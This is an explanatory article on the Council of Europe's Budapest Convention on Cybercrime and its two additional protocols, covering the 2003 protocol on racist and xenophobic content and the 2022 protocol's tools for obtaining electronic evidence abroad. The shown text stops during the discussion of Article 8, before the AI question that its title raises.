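# Additional protocols to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and whether the Council of Europe's AI convention could gain a safety protocol the same way

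## What is the Budapest Convention, and what does an additional protocol do?

The Convention on Cybercrime, which most lawyers call the Budapest Convention, is a treaty on computer crime and electronic evidence. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. States that join must criminalise certain acts, give their police and prosecutors certain powers, and help one another's investigations. Two later treaties, called additional protocols, add to it. The First Protocol, of 2003, covers racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems. The Second Protocol, of 2022, covers electronic evidence held abroad.

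In 2024 the Council of Europe opened another treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention). The two cybercrime protocols are useful evidence on whether a protocol could extend that treaty to the safety of the most capable AI systems. To interpret that evidence, readers need some knowledge of how the Budapest Convention works and what a protocol to it can change.

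### Offences, powers and co-operation

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) has three working parts, and each requires a party, meaning a state that has accepted the treaty as binding, to adjust its own law and practice. The treaty does not punish anyone directly, so a Portuguese court would still try a hacker in Lisbon under Portuguese law.

Articles 2 to 10 list the conduct that parties must criminalise. Article 2 covers illegal access, which means intentionally getting into all or part of a computer system without right. The other offences include intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, trading in hacking tools, computer fraud and forgery, child sexual abuse material, and copyright infringement on a commercial scale. Courts must be able to impose prison sentences for these offences.

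Articles 16 to 21 cover investigative powers. Computer data can vanish within days, often because a provider routinely deletes its logs, so Article 16 requires each country to let its authorities order whoever holds specified data to preserve them. An order can last up to ninety days, and national law may allow renewal. Investigators must also be able to compel people to hand over data, search and seize computers, intercept content, and collect traffic data in real time. Traffic data describe a communication's origin, destination, time and duration, but not its content. Article 15 requires domestic law to place safeguards on all these powers that protect human rights and respect proportionality.

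The third part, Articles 23 to 35, deals with suspects and servers in other countries. Suppose French police trace a break-in at a hospital to a machine in Japan. Each country must staff a contact point day and night, and through it France can ask Japan to preserve the data. Japan must do so for at least sixty days. It has few grounds for refusing, chiefly that the case concerns a political offence or that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France uses the time to prepare a request for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for asking another state's authorities to obtain evidence. That stage is slower because Japanese law and any treaty between the two countries set the conditions for handing over the data.

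The convention's powers cover far more than its fairly short list of offences. Under Article 14, parties must apply them to those offences, to any other crime committed by means of a computer system, and to the collection of electronic evidence of any crime at all, such as phone messages needed in a murder inquiry. Mutual assistance under Articles 23 and 25 has the same scope. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, a page for governments considering joining, lists terrorism and election interference among the crimes that the convention helps to investigate.

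There are exceptions. The power to intercept content covers only serious offences, which each state defines for itself. The extradition article covers only the convention's own offences, and only where both states' laws allow a sentence of at least a year.

So the convention's powers have a wider scope than its list of offences. Investigators can use the powers for an act that isn't on the list, provided that it is a crime in their own country. Listing an act requires the other parties to make it a crime too. This matters mostly across borders, because the convention lets a state apply its own conditions to requests for help, and one common condition is dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If both have had to criminalise the same act, dual criminality is largely no longer an obstacle, and extradition becomes possible.

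### How a state joins

Members of the Council of Europe may sign the convention, and so may the non-members that helped write it: the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. A state that signs signals that it intends to join, but it does not have to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it. Two states have signed but not ratified.

A signatory commits to the treaty by ratifying it, which means depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. States that did not sign can join by accession. According to a Council of Europe leaflet on treaty procedure, accession has the same legal effect as ratification and is the usual route for non-members.

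Entry into force is the date from which the obligations apply. The convention needed consent from five states, including at least three Council of Europe members, and took effect in July 2004. For each state that joins later, it applies from the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Press reports tend to blur these stages. Trend's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai ratifies Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* describes a parliamentary vote of 30 September 2026, which was a domestic step. Kazakhstan gave its consent internationally on 14 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, and its obligations begin on 1 February 2027.

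A non-member that took no part in the drafting also needs an invitation. Its government writes to the Secretary General, normally with a law or draft law to show that it can meet the obligations. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, may then invite it, but only if every existing party consents. Each state that joins therefore gains a veto over later invitations. An invitation now lasts five years.

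| State | Invited | Acceded | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu | December 2021 | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | April 2023 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Papua New Guinea | October 2024 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Seychelles | June 2025 | September 2026 | January 2027 |

Most of the delay in joining the convention can be domestic. Vanuatu was invited only ten weeks after it expressed interest, but its parliament did not pass the legislation for ratification until almost three years later, according to the Government of Vanuatu's *Vanuatu Deposits Instrument for Accession to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Papua New Guinea took nineteen months to join after the invitation announced in the Council of Europe's *Kenya, Malawi and Papua New Guinea invited to accede to the Convention* (2024), and Seychelles took fifteen. An invitation also brings observer status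 in the committee where the parties meet, according to the Council of Europe's *Seychelles invited to accede to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), so a government can follow the work before it commits itself.

The convention had 84 parties as of 22 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) gave the total in May 2026 as 82, with two signatories and 13 invited states, and the Dutch Treaty Database has since recorded the accessions of Seychelles and Kazakhstan. The Council of Europe counts a state as a party from the day it deposits its ratification or accession document. The convention is in force for 82 of the 84 and will enter into force for the other two in early 2027. Growth has been steady. In January 2026 the Council of Europe counted 97 parties, signatories and invited states together, almost double the number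 in 2013.

The convention also influences states that have not joined it. By the Council of Europe's count, 164 states had used it as a guide or source for their legislation by December 2025. But copying the convention's definitions into national law does not entitle a state to other countries' help, which is a large part of what states gain by joining.

### Reservations, declarations and the committee

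Parties can accept different terms by making reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of a provision for the state making them. The convention allows reservations only under nine listed provisions. New Zealand, which acceded in August 2025, made one so that certain warrants for intercepting traffic data would not be available for offences that carry less than seven years in prison.

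In a declaration, by contrast, a state chooses among options that the treaty already offers, or explains how it will apply the treaty. A state may declare that it will treat unauthorised access as a crime only where the intruder got past security measures. New Zealand declared that, for the time being, its accession would not extend to Tokelau, a Pacific territory it administers. The Dutch Treaty Database labels even the addresses of contact offices as an "added reservation", so a state with a long entry there may have opted out of very little.

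The parties meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, or T-CY. Article 46 of the convention provides for periodic consultations on how the treaty is working and whether to supplement or amend it. According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the T-CY assesses how parties have implemented their obligations, adopts guidance notes on using the existing text, and prepares new legal instruments. The T-CY prepared the Second Protocol. The First Protocol is older than the committee, which marked its twentieth anniversary in June 2026.

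At that anniversary meeting, the T-CY adopted a study of virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, according to the Council of Europe's *T-CY adopts mapping study on virtual assets and endorses CyberSPEX templates* (2026). The Council of Europe's record of the meeting's decisions also lists artificial intelligence among the emerging challenges that the parties should keep addressing. Such studies and decisions can help prepare for a new treaty, but they can't place new obligations on states unless governments consent again.

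### What a protocol can widen

The Council of Europe's treaty glossary defines a protocol as an instrument that complements, amends or modifies a main treaty. Both cybercrime protocols complement the convention without changing its text. Each is a separate treaty, with its own signatures, ratifications and date of entry into force. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the First Protocol says that its purpose is to supplement the convention "as between the Parties to the Protocol", so other parties to the convention continue to apply it without the protocol.

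Two rules follow, and they pull in different directions. A state cannot be party to a protocol while it stays outside the convention, since the protocols rely on the convention's definitions, powers and channels for co-operation. But a party to the convention never has to join a protocol. It can ignore both for good and keep every right it had. (An amendment is a different matter: it takes effect only when all the parties have accepted it.)

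As a result, states have accepted different combinations of the treaties. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 38 parties to the First Protocol as of 2 June 2026. Four states had ratified the Second Protocol and another 48 had signed it. Only Serbia had consented to all three treaties. Between any two countries, only the treaties both have accepted apply. France had joined the First Protocol but only signed the Second, while Japan had ratified the Second but not joined the First, so in the hospital case they would have had to rely on the convention alone. France and Serbia were also both parties to the First Protocol, and Japan and Serbia had both ratified the Second.

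When people say that a protocol "widens the scope" of a treaty, they can mean any of three quite different changes, and treating these as the same causes much confusion.

An additional protocol can extend a treaty to conduct it had left out, as the First Protocol attempts to do. A summary of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) describes it as extending the convention's offences, procedures and co-operation to racist and xenophobic propaganda. This slightly overstates the change to procedures, because Article 14 of the convention already covered electronic evidence of any crime. The bigger change is that states which join the protocol must make the conduct criminal.

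An additional protocol can also give investigators new powers to pursue existing crimes. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) aims to do this through what its full title calls "enhanced co-operation and disclosure of electronic evidence", and it adds no offences.

Expanding the convention can also mean adding member states. Neither protocol is meant to do this, and neither could do it alone, because only parties to the convention can join a protocol. New countries join the convention itself by ratifying or acceding to it. China, India and Russia are outside it, and no protocol could bind them unless they joined the convention too.

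## Why did racist and xenophobic content need a separate protocol in 2003?

The governments that negotiated the Budapest Convention could not agree on whether racist speech should be a crime, so they left it out and dealt with it in a separate treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), there was significant support for making it an offence to distribute racist propaganda through computer systems, but some delegations objected strongly on free expression grounds.

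Those delegations did not need a majority. Negotiators generally adopted provisions by consensus, without voting, according to the US Department of Justice's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, and this gave the United States real influence over the text. The supporters probably also had a practical reason to give way, because so many internet companies and servers were in the United States that a cybercrime treaty without it would have been much less useful to everyone else.

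The convention covers child sexual abuse material, which the negotiating states were all willing to punish in some form, so they did not leave out racist and xenophobic material simply because it was content.

The drafting committee passed the question to the European Committee on Crime Problems, which oversees the Council of Europe's criminal-law work. In 2001 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, called for a protocol immediately, and the Committee of Ministers assigned a new group of experts to define the offences and settle how far the convention's investigative powers would apply to them. The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol on 7 November 2002. It opened for signature in January 2003 and took effect on 1 March 2006.

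American officials took part in these talks too, although they doubted that the outcome would be compatible with the US Constitution. They consulted technology companies and public interest groups during the negotiations. They concluded that the final version was not compatible and told the Council of Europe that the United States would not join the protocol. The United States still ratified the convention later.

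### The offences, article by article

The protocol's offences all involve a computer system and cover only acts committed intentionally and "without right". The phrase "without right" comes from the convention and allows exceptions for conduct that national law treats as justified, such as police work or academic research.

Article 2 of the protocol defines racist and xenophobic material as writing, images or any other representation of ideas or theories that advocates, promotes or incites hatred, discrimination or violence against people because of their race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Religion counts only when it is used as a pretext for one of these grounds. An attack on "Muslims" that was really aimed at Pakistanis would probably meet the definition, but an attack on Catholics for their doctrine would not. The definition does not cover sexual orientation, gender or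 disability.

The drafters wanted the definition to depend on what material may lead people to do rather than on the feelings or beliefs it expresses. They only partly succeeded, because hatred is itself a feeling. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes it as "intense dislike or enmity", which leaves national courts a lot to interpret. "Discrimination" is more clearly defined, because the drafters took its meaning from European Court of Human Rights case law, where it is a difference in treatment without an objective and reasonable justification.

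The main offence, in Article 3, is distributing such material or making it available to the public. This includes posting it in an open forum and compiling links that help people find it. Private messages fall outside the article because the European Convention on Human Rights protects correspondence. Whether a message was private depends mainly on whom the sender meant to reach, which a court can infer from the message's content, the technology used, any security measures, the number of recipients and their relationship to the sender. A password-protected forum is still public if anyone can get a password.

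Under Article 3, an internet company that only carries or hosts racist and xenophobic material is not liable unless it has the criminal intent that national law requires. It also does not have to monitor its users.

Article 4 covers threats to commit a serious crime against people because they belong to one of the protected groups. Each state decides which crimes are serious. The article includes private threats, whereas Article 3 excludes private messages. The drafters acknowledged that most countries already punished threats in general, so the article changes little for many states.

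Article 5 covers public insults, meaning expressions that harm a person's honour or dignity because of the group they belong to. A racist joke posted on a public page could be covered, but the same joke emailed to one friend is not.

Article 6 deals with material that denies, grossly minimises, approves or justifies genocide or crimes against humanity. It applies only to crimes recognised in a final and binding decision by the Nuremberg tribunal of 1945 or by a later international court whose jurisdiction the state accepts, such as the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. A post denying a massacre that no such court has judged falls outside Article 6, even if historians have documented the killing well.

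Under Article 7, states must also punish people who deliberately help others commit these offences. The drafters left out attempts because they considered many of the offences already preparatory.

Article 8 applies the convention's rules on company liability, penalties and jurisdiction to the new offences, along with its articles on investigative powers and co-operation. Those powers could already be used to gather evidence of any crime, so the change mostly helps with extradition and with requests for help that depend on dual criminality.

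### How much can a state leave out?

Three of the four main offences come with opt-outs.

| Article | What a state may do | What it must still punish |
|---|---|---|
| 3, dissemination | Leave advocacy of discrimination unpunished if it is not associated with hatred or violence and other effective remedies exist. Where free-speech principles rule out those remedies, leave them out too | Public distribution of material that advocates hatred or violence |
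| 4, threats | No opt-out | All threats that the article covers |
| 5, insults | Require that the insult actually exposes people to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or decline to apply the article | Nothing, if it declines the whole article |
| 6, genocide denial | Require that denial or gross minimisation is intended to incite hatred, discrimination or violence, or decline to apply the article | Nothing, if it declines the whole article |

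A government must choose its opt-outs when it signs or joins. The only other reservations it may make or carry over are certain ones that the convention itself allows, such as those on jurisdiction. It is supposed to withdraw a reservation "as soon as circumstances so permit", and the Secretary General may ask about progress, but there is no deadline.

A state that used every opt-out would still have to punish anyone who publicly distributes material advocating racial hatred or violence, makes a racist threat, or deliberately helps with either. It would also have to make the convention's powers and channels for co-operation available for those offences.

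Norway comes close to this minimum. *Presentation notes from Eirik Trønnes Hansen, senior adviser, NCIS Norway* (Hansen, 2023; NCIS is the national criminal investigation service) describes the reservations to Articles 3, 5 and 6 that Norway made when it ratified the protocol in April 2008. Under Article 3, Norway took the wider exemption, which also removes the duty to provide other remedies. It applies Articles 5 and 6 only to what its reservations call "hatred offences", which in practice means conduct already covered by its own hate-speech law.

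That law is section 185 of Norway's penal code, which *Guidance to the implementation of the protocol on Xenophobia and Racism* (Hansen, 2023) discusses alongside the reservations. The section provides for up to three years in prison for publicly threatening or insulting people, or promoting hatred, persecution or contempt of them, on listed grounds, including religion in its own right, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. Norwegian law therefore protects more groups than the protocol does, but it also leaves more offensive speech legal.

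An expert committee had worked out this position in 2007 by comparing the protocol with Norwegian case law. It found that the courts applied the hate-speech provision only to grossly offensive statements and that "Norway for Norwegians", for example, was protected speech. The committee also found no case in which the Supreme Court had upheld a conviction for genocide denial. The closest case involved a schoolteacher who had told a newspaper that a French historian's doubts about the gas chambers seemed very credible. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, but for other remarks in the interview, including that Jews in Norway should emigrate or live in isolated communities.

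Denmark also made a reservation to Article 6, and a Swedish law committee advised Sweden to do the same. The Norwegian committee cited both, partly because it wanted Nordic law to stay consistent. These are only three neighbours with similar legal traditions, so their choices can't show how common opt-outs are among the protocol's other parties.

### One post in three countries

Suppose a man in France writes on a public web page that the 1994 genocide in Rwanda never happened. A company in the United States hosts the page, and a woman in Norway reads the post. France and Norway are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not. Assume that France applies Article 6 in full.

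France must treat the post as a crime because the international tribunal for Rwanda has recognised the genocide in final judgments and the page is public. French courts must be able to try the author because he acted on French territory. French police can search his computer and order companies in France to hand over data. Article 6 would not apply if he had written the same words in a private message to his brother.

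The United States does not have to criminalise anything, and the host can lawfully keep the post online. Even between its parties, the protocol contains no duty to remove material. The US Department of Justice says American authorities don't have to help investigate activity that the protocol prohibits, which is right as far as the protocol goes. But both countries belong to the convention, and its rules on mutual assistance cover electronic evidence of any crime, so France could still request the account records. The United States would then need a ground for refusing, and the department points out that the convention lets the country deny help that would violate the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The United States might still have to preserve the records for a while, because the convention gives states few grounds for refusing to do so. If the author used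 a false name and only the American company can identify him, a refusal to hand over the records may end the French case.

In Norway, the woman commits no offence by reading the post, since Article 6 is about distribution. If she reposts it, Norway does not have to punish her as long as the post only denies the genocide. If the post also calls Tutsi people vermin, section 185 could well apply, and Norway could no longer rely on its reservation to avoid treating the post as a crime.

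Norway's duty to assist depends largely on the same distinction. If France asks for data about the Norwegian who reposted the denial, Norway may require dual criminality, as Hansen notes it often does, and a bare denial would probably fail that test. He suggests looking at what else the person said. A foreign case may focus on Holocaust denial, while a related statement, such as the schoolteacher's demand that Jews emigrate, is criminal in Norway. If the author moved to Oslo, France also could not use the convention to have him extradited for denial alone, but hate speech punishable by up to three years in prison would meet the convention's one-year threshold.

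If the post were instead a threat to kill a Tutsi neighbour, France and Norway would both have to punish it, with no opt-out, and American law punishes such threats too. All three could co-operate, but they probably could have done so without the protocol. It imposes its firmest duties where national laws already agreed and lets states opt out where they disagreed most.

### The free-speech dispute

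The Justice Department does not say which article it considers unconstitutional, but Article 3 is the most likely. The United States could have declined Articles 5 and 6 entirely, and Article 4 deals with threats, which American law can punish. Article 3 requires states to punish the distribution of material that advocates racial hatred or violence, and its opt-outs cover only discrimination that is not associated with either. In the United States, promoting hatred is generally legal, and since 1969 the Supreme Court has allowed punishment for advocating violence only where the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

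A broader opt-out might have let the United States in. It would then have joined a protocol that required almost nothing new of it.

The Norwegian committee accepted that hate speech could be a crime, but objected instead to a ban on statements about historical events. It thought such a ban would establish one version of history by law and stop people from criticising it. It also expected deniers to move their discussions into closed circles where nobody argued with them, and thought prosecution could turn some of them into martyrs. The committee recognised that countries with a different experience of the Second World War might strike a different balance.

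The drafters relied mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights. They accepted that Article 10 protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But it also lets states restrict speech to protect the rights of others, and the drafters saw the protocol as setting out where racist expression violates those rights. On genocide denial, they cited the 1998 judgment in *Lehideux and Isorni*, in which the European Court of Human Rights said that denial of clearly established facts such as the Holocaust loses the protection of Article 10. The Court made this point in passing. The case concerned a newspaper advertisement defending Marshal Pétain, the head of France's wartime Vichy government, and the Court found that France had violated the applicants' freedom of expression.

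The drafters could also point to limits in the text, such as the intent requirement, the exclusion of private messages from most offences, and the opt-outs. According to the preamble, the protocol is not intended to affect established principles of free expression in national legal systems.

For states under the European Court's jurisdiction, this is a fairly good answer to the claim that the protocol violates human rights law. It does not answer the Norwegian committee, which argued mostly that a ban would be unwise, and that could be true even if human rights law permits one. It also has no legal force for the United States, which is not bound by the European Convention. The preamble doesn't help the Americans much either, because although it may guide how courts interpret the protocol, it creates no exemption, and the protocol allows only the reservations it lists. Norway's committee quoted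 the preamble in support of its position and still recommended a reservation.

### What has the protocol changed?

The Council of Europe published a study of the protocol in December 2023 to mark the protocol's twentieth anniversary. The study was meant to help states implement the protocol and to encourage more of them to join, according to the announcement, *Countering online xenophobia and racism* (Council of Europe, 2023). The Octopus Project, a Council of Europe programme on cybercrime, prepared the study with Alexander Brown of the University of East Anglia.

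Brown's *Implementing the Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime on Xenophobia and Racism* draws partly on a questionnaire about good practices. France, Germany, Norway, Slovakia and Spain completed it, five of the protocol's 35 parties at the time. Serbia sent additional material, as did Brazil, which was not a party. The study also used country reports by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, keyword searches of the European Court's case law, and academic literature on hate speech and hate crime.

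The study mostly recommends enforcement practices, including hotlines and online forms for reporting hate speech, specialised police units and prosecutors, more training, and better statistics on offences. It also found value in courts interpreting existing national law to fit the protocol, which can spare a country from passing a new statute. Some of its ideas go well beyond what the protocol requires, such as making senior managers of social media platforms criminally liable or amending a constitution to recognise limits on hate speech.

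The Council of Europe's *Implementing the First Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2023), a presentation of findings from a questionnaire on good practices, lists five effects of the protocol: a more consistent legal framework, more clarity for service providers, help in meeting dual criminality, a greater expectation of justice for victims, and more awareness of the harm. These are all plausible, but the presentation contains no count of prosecutions, convictions or requests for assistance, and no comparison of national laws before and after ratification. The questionnaire was also not suited to measuring effects, because it gathered examples of what works from states willing to supply them and would tend to miss parties where the protocol has made no difference.

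Some evidence is less favourable. A Council of Europe (2009) report on hate speech, published three years after the protocol took effect, said that efforts to harmonise national laws, including the protocol, had met a series of difficulties. Hansen reports that Norway has had few criminal cases about racism compared with the number of possibly racist statements made there. He also notes that these cases usually begin with a complaint from an individual, which suggests that the number of prosecutions may depend as much on complaints and police resources as on which offences are in the penal code.

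European Union law makes the protocol's effect even harder to isolate. In November 2008 the EU adopted a framework decision on racism and xenophobia, a binding law that gave member states two years to make public incitement to racial violence or hatred punishable, online or offline. They also had to punish people for publicly denying, condoning or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes where this was likely to incite violence or hatred.

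Twenty of the 38 parties listed in the Council of Europe's *First Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* are EU members, so both the protocol and the EU framework decision applied to them. Four of the five states that answered the questionnaire are also EU members. Similar wording in a national law doesn't show which instrument prompted it, because the protocol's drafters wrote their definition taking into account a November 2001 European Commission proposal for what became the framework decision.

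Inside the EU, the framework decision probably explains more of the change. It applied to every member, including those that hadn't joined the protocol, and since December 2014 the Commission has been able to take governments to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry it out. The Council of Europe has no comparable power to enforce the protocol. Comparing the seven EU members that haven't joined the protocol with the twenty that have would help show how much it contributed. If both groups' laws changed in much the same way, the protocol can't have added much.

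The framework decision did not require EU members to make racist insult an offence, or to punish advocacy of discrimination that involves no hatred or violence. If a member created either offence, that would be better evidence of the protocol's own influence. But the protocol also lets states avoid both duties.

The protocol's effect should be easier to see outside the EU, although candidates for membership such as Serbia and Albania have separate reasons to copy EU law. In Norway, which is neither a member nor a candidate, the protocol led to a thorough review of the criminal law on racist speech. The government chose to make reservations where that law fell short of Articles 3, 5 and 6.

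## What does the 2022 protocol let investigators obtain from abroad?

The Second Protocol is meant to make it easier to get evidence from abroad, and it creates no new offences. Police often find that a company in another country holds the evidence they need, even when the offender and the victim live in the same town. Mutual legal assistance, the formal way of getting that evidence, was too slow for many investigations.

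Articles 6 to 12 of the protocol offer seven ways to speed up cross-border investigations. Nobody can use them yet, because the protocol can't take effect until five states have ratified it. The Council of Europe's web page *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed four ratifications in autumn 2026.

### How slow was mutual legal assistance?

The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) asked governments about this in 2013 and adopted its findings in December 2014. Its *T-CY assessment report* (2014) describes response times of six to 24 months, which "appear to be the norm". Authorities abandoned many requests and the investigations that depended on them.

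That range is only an impression. Replies came from 36 parties and three observer states, and most of them could not say how many requests for stored data they handled. Among those that could, Turkey sent 364 requests in 2012 and received 11, while Australia sent 97 in 2011–12 and received 10. The United States reported sending and receiving "hundreds". The numbers are probably low partly because investigators avoided the procedure when they could.

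Investigators usually asked a foreign police force informally instead. Police forces seem to have exchanged information this way ten to fifty times as often as governments used mutual legal assistance, but courts often could not accept the results as evidence. Investigators also wrote directly to foreign companies, particularly American ones. Some companies answered, on conditions that the Cybercrime Convention Committee found unclear, but courts in some countries still could not use the data without a formal request.

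Governments said they most often asked for subscriber information, which is data that identify a customer, such as a name, address or payment details. They asked for traffic data less often, and for the content of messages less often still. Officials who handled requests for mutual legal assistance therefore spent much of their time finding out whose account something was, and the T-CY concluded that a quicker way to do this would reduce the burden on the whole system.

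Governments caused some of the delay themselves. They sent requests that were incomplete, too broad or badly translated, and did not make full use of what the convention already offered. Of the T-CY's 24 recommendations, 18 did not call for a new treaty. They included hiring more staff who understood technology, training prosecutors and judges, and sending requests electronically. The other six were changes that might need a protocol, such as faster disclosure of a subscriber's identity, rules on approaching foreign companies, and joint investigation teams.

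### From mandate to adoption

At the meeting where it adopted the assessment, the T-CY also set up a working group, the Cloud Evidence Group, on evidence in the cloud, meaning data that companies keep on remote servers, sometimes in several countries. The Council of Europe gave the group until December 2016 to propose solutions. The group's final report, the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Criminal justice access to electronic evidence in the cloud* (2016), came out that September.

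The group concluded that authorities would only ever record and investigate a "minuscule share" of offences involving electronic evidence, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022). It still wanted to keep mutual legal assistance, and it recommended practical improvements to the procedure, according to *Evidence in the cloud and the rule of law in cyberspace*, an article published by the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe. The article notes doubts that mutual legal assistance suits evidence that can vanish quickly, but describes it as still the most widely accepted means of obtaining evidence.

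The parties wanted better access to evidence. They decided that the convention itself needed no amendment and that its list of crimes was long enough. On 8 June 2017 the T-CY approved terms of reference for a protocol, acting on its own initiative under Article 46 of the convention. The Committee of Ministers learned of this six days later. For the First Protocol, the Committee of Ministers had itself assigned the drafting to a group of experts.

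Drafting began in September 2017 and was supposed to finish in December 2019. The T-CY extended the deadline twice, the second time to May 2021. By then it had held 10 drafting plenaries, 16 meetings of a smaller drafting group and, after the pandemic began, more than 65 online meetings. The European Commission negotiated on behalf of the EU's member states from 2019. The T-CY also held six rounds of consultation with civil society groups, companies and data protection experts.

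The protocol leaves out rules for undercover investigations online and for extending computer searches. Many parties were keen on both, but the drafters found that they needed more work and consultation than the timetable allowed, and suggested dealing with them separately, possibly in another treaty.

The T-CY approved the draft on 28 May 2021 and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 November. The protocol opened for signature on 12 May 2022, almost five years after the mandate and more than seven after the assessment.

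### Who receives the request?

Like the convention's own powers, the tools apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence. But investigators can use them only in a specific criminal investigation or proceeding, so they do not allow bulk collection. States that join both protocols must also make the tools available to one another for the First Protocol's offences.

Only two of the seven tools let an investigator go directly to a private company. The others depend on authorities in the state where the company, witness or suspect is.

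| Tool | Who receives the request | What it can obtain | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name request (Article 6) | A private company that registers domain names | The name and contact details of the person or firm that registered a domain | Whatever the request specifies |
| Direct order (Article 7) | A private service provider, sometimes with notice to its government | Subscriber information | 30 days, or longer if the order allows |
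| Order through the other state (Article 8) | The other state's authorities | Subscriber information and traffic data | 45 days to serve the provider, then 20 days for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data |
| Emergency disclosure (Article 9) | The other state's round-the-clock contact point | Any stored data, including content | As fast as possible, with no number of days |
| Emergency mutual assistance (Article 10) | The other state's office for mutual assistance | Any help that mutual assistance can provide | As fast as possible, with no number of days |
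| Video hearing (Article 11) | The other state's office for mutual assistance | Testimony or a statement | None |
| Joint investigation (Article 12) | The other state's police, prosecutors or judges | Shared evidence and co-ordinated action | None |

Human rights and data protection rules in Articles 13 and 14 apply to all seven.

### Going straight to a company

Criminals often use websites for phishing or spreading malicious software. Anyone could once look up who had registered a website's address, but companies now restrict access to some of this information. Article 6 lets an investigator request it directly from a registrar, which sells domain names, or a registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com or .fr. The investigator must identify the domain and confirm that the information is relevant to a specific investigation, but does not need to describe the facts of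 the case, which are usually confidential.

The company can refuse, because its government has to permit disclosure, subject to reasonable conditions, but does not have to compel it. An investigator whose country's law requires a formal order can send one, but it counts only as a request abroad. After a refusal, the investigator can ask the company for its reasons and consult an authority in the company's country about other ways to get the information.

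The more ambitious Article 7 lets authorities in one country send an order for subscriber information to a service provider in another, without first asking the other country's government to act. The convention already allowed orders to providers that were in the investigators' own country or offered services there. Article 7 adds providers that meet neither condition, as long as they are physically present in another state that has joined the protocol.

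The order must name the offence and describe in detail the information sought. Investigators must also tell the provider which law authorises the order, what penalty the offence carries and when to reply, but they do not have to explain the facts of the case. They can ask the provider to keep the order secret from the customer. The Council of Europe warns that whether the provider will do so depends on local law and the provider's own policy, so investigators should check both before sending the order.

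The word "order" is slightly misleading, because the protocol lets each state decide whether to oblige its providers to comply. The state must only ensure that they can lawfully comply and that they don't become liable merely for doing so in good faith. If a provider refuses, or does not hand over the data within thirty days or any longer period set in the order, the investigators cannot enforce the order themselves. They have to go through the provider's government, under Article 8 or another form of mutual assistance.

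Governments can also keep some control over what their companies disclose. Under Article 7 of the Council of Europe protocol, a state may:

- require notice of every order sent to its providers, or of some of them, along with a summary of the facts;
- require providers to consult it before disclosing data in certain circumstances, though not every time;
- insist that a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority issues or supervises the order.

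A state that receives notice, or that a provider consults, can stop the disclosure if it might harm one of the state's own investigations, or if the state could have refused the same request under mutual assistance. It must give the investigators its reasons. They can still try Article 8, but the same government would decide, and would quite likely refuse again.

A state can opt out of Article 7 entirely, or exclude certain access numbers if disclosing them under the article would conflict with fundamental principles of its legal system. The second option exists largely because some countries treat certain internet addresses as traffic data, which they protect more strongly than subscriber information. In either case the state loses the right to send the same kind of order to companies abroad, which gives governments a reason not to opt out. The First Protocol mostly lacks this deterrent,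 because a state that declines to punish racist insults gives up little that its own police want. Opponents of direct disclosure have still objected to Article 7 more than to the other tools.

### Using the other state's power to compel

Article 8 lets investigators use another state's authorities to compel a provider there to produce subscriber information or traffic data. The investigators send an order to those authorities, who must give it effect, either by treating it like a domestic order, endorsing it or issuing their own. The law of the provider's own country then requires it to produce the data.

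Investigators must give the other state more information than they would give a company under Article 7. They must summarize the facts, explain why the data are relevant and say why they think the provider has them. The other state's authorities cannot pass this information to the provider without the investigators' consent. Some states may ask for more, particularly for traffic data.

The protocol, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2021), sets the deadlines. Once the authorities have all the information they need, they must make reasonable efforts to serve the provider within 45 days. They must then order it to produce subscriber information within 20 days and traffic data within 45. If each stage takes the full time, subscriber information arrives after about 65 days and traffic data after about 90.

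That would be much faster than the six to 24 months in the T-CY's assessment, but the two are not quite comparable. The assessment recorded what governments said happened in practice, while Article 8 sets targets. The time limits do not start to run until the request is complete, and incomplete requests were one of the problems the T-CY found. A provider may also object or miss the deadline. The drafters asked for "reasonable efforts" because authorities cannot control every cause of delay. The offices that handle these orders may also be the ones that were understaffed in 2014, and the treaty deadlines do not come with funding for more staff.

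The protocol should speed up requests somewhat, because states must accept them in electronic form and investigators have to supply less information than they would for ordinary mutual assistance. A standard form could speed them up further.

The other state may refuse on any ground that the convention already allows for mutual assistance, though the drafters wanted states to use these grounds sparingly. It can also attach conditions or postpone its answer. It must tell the investigators what it decides.

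Article 8 also lets a state opt out of handling traffic data, but a state that does so can no longer send orders for traffic data to others under this article. It cannot exclude subscriber information, so a state that rejects direct orders under Article 7 must still help investigators identify account holders when they ask its authorities.

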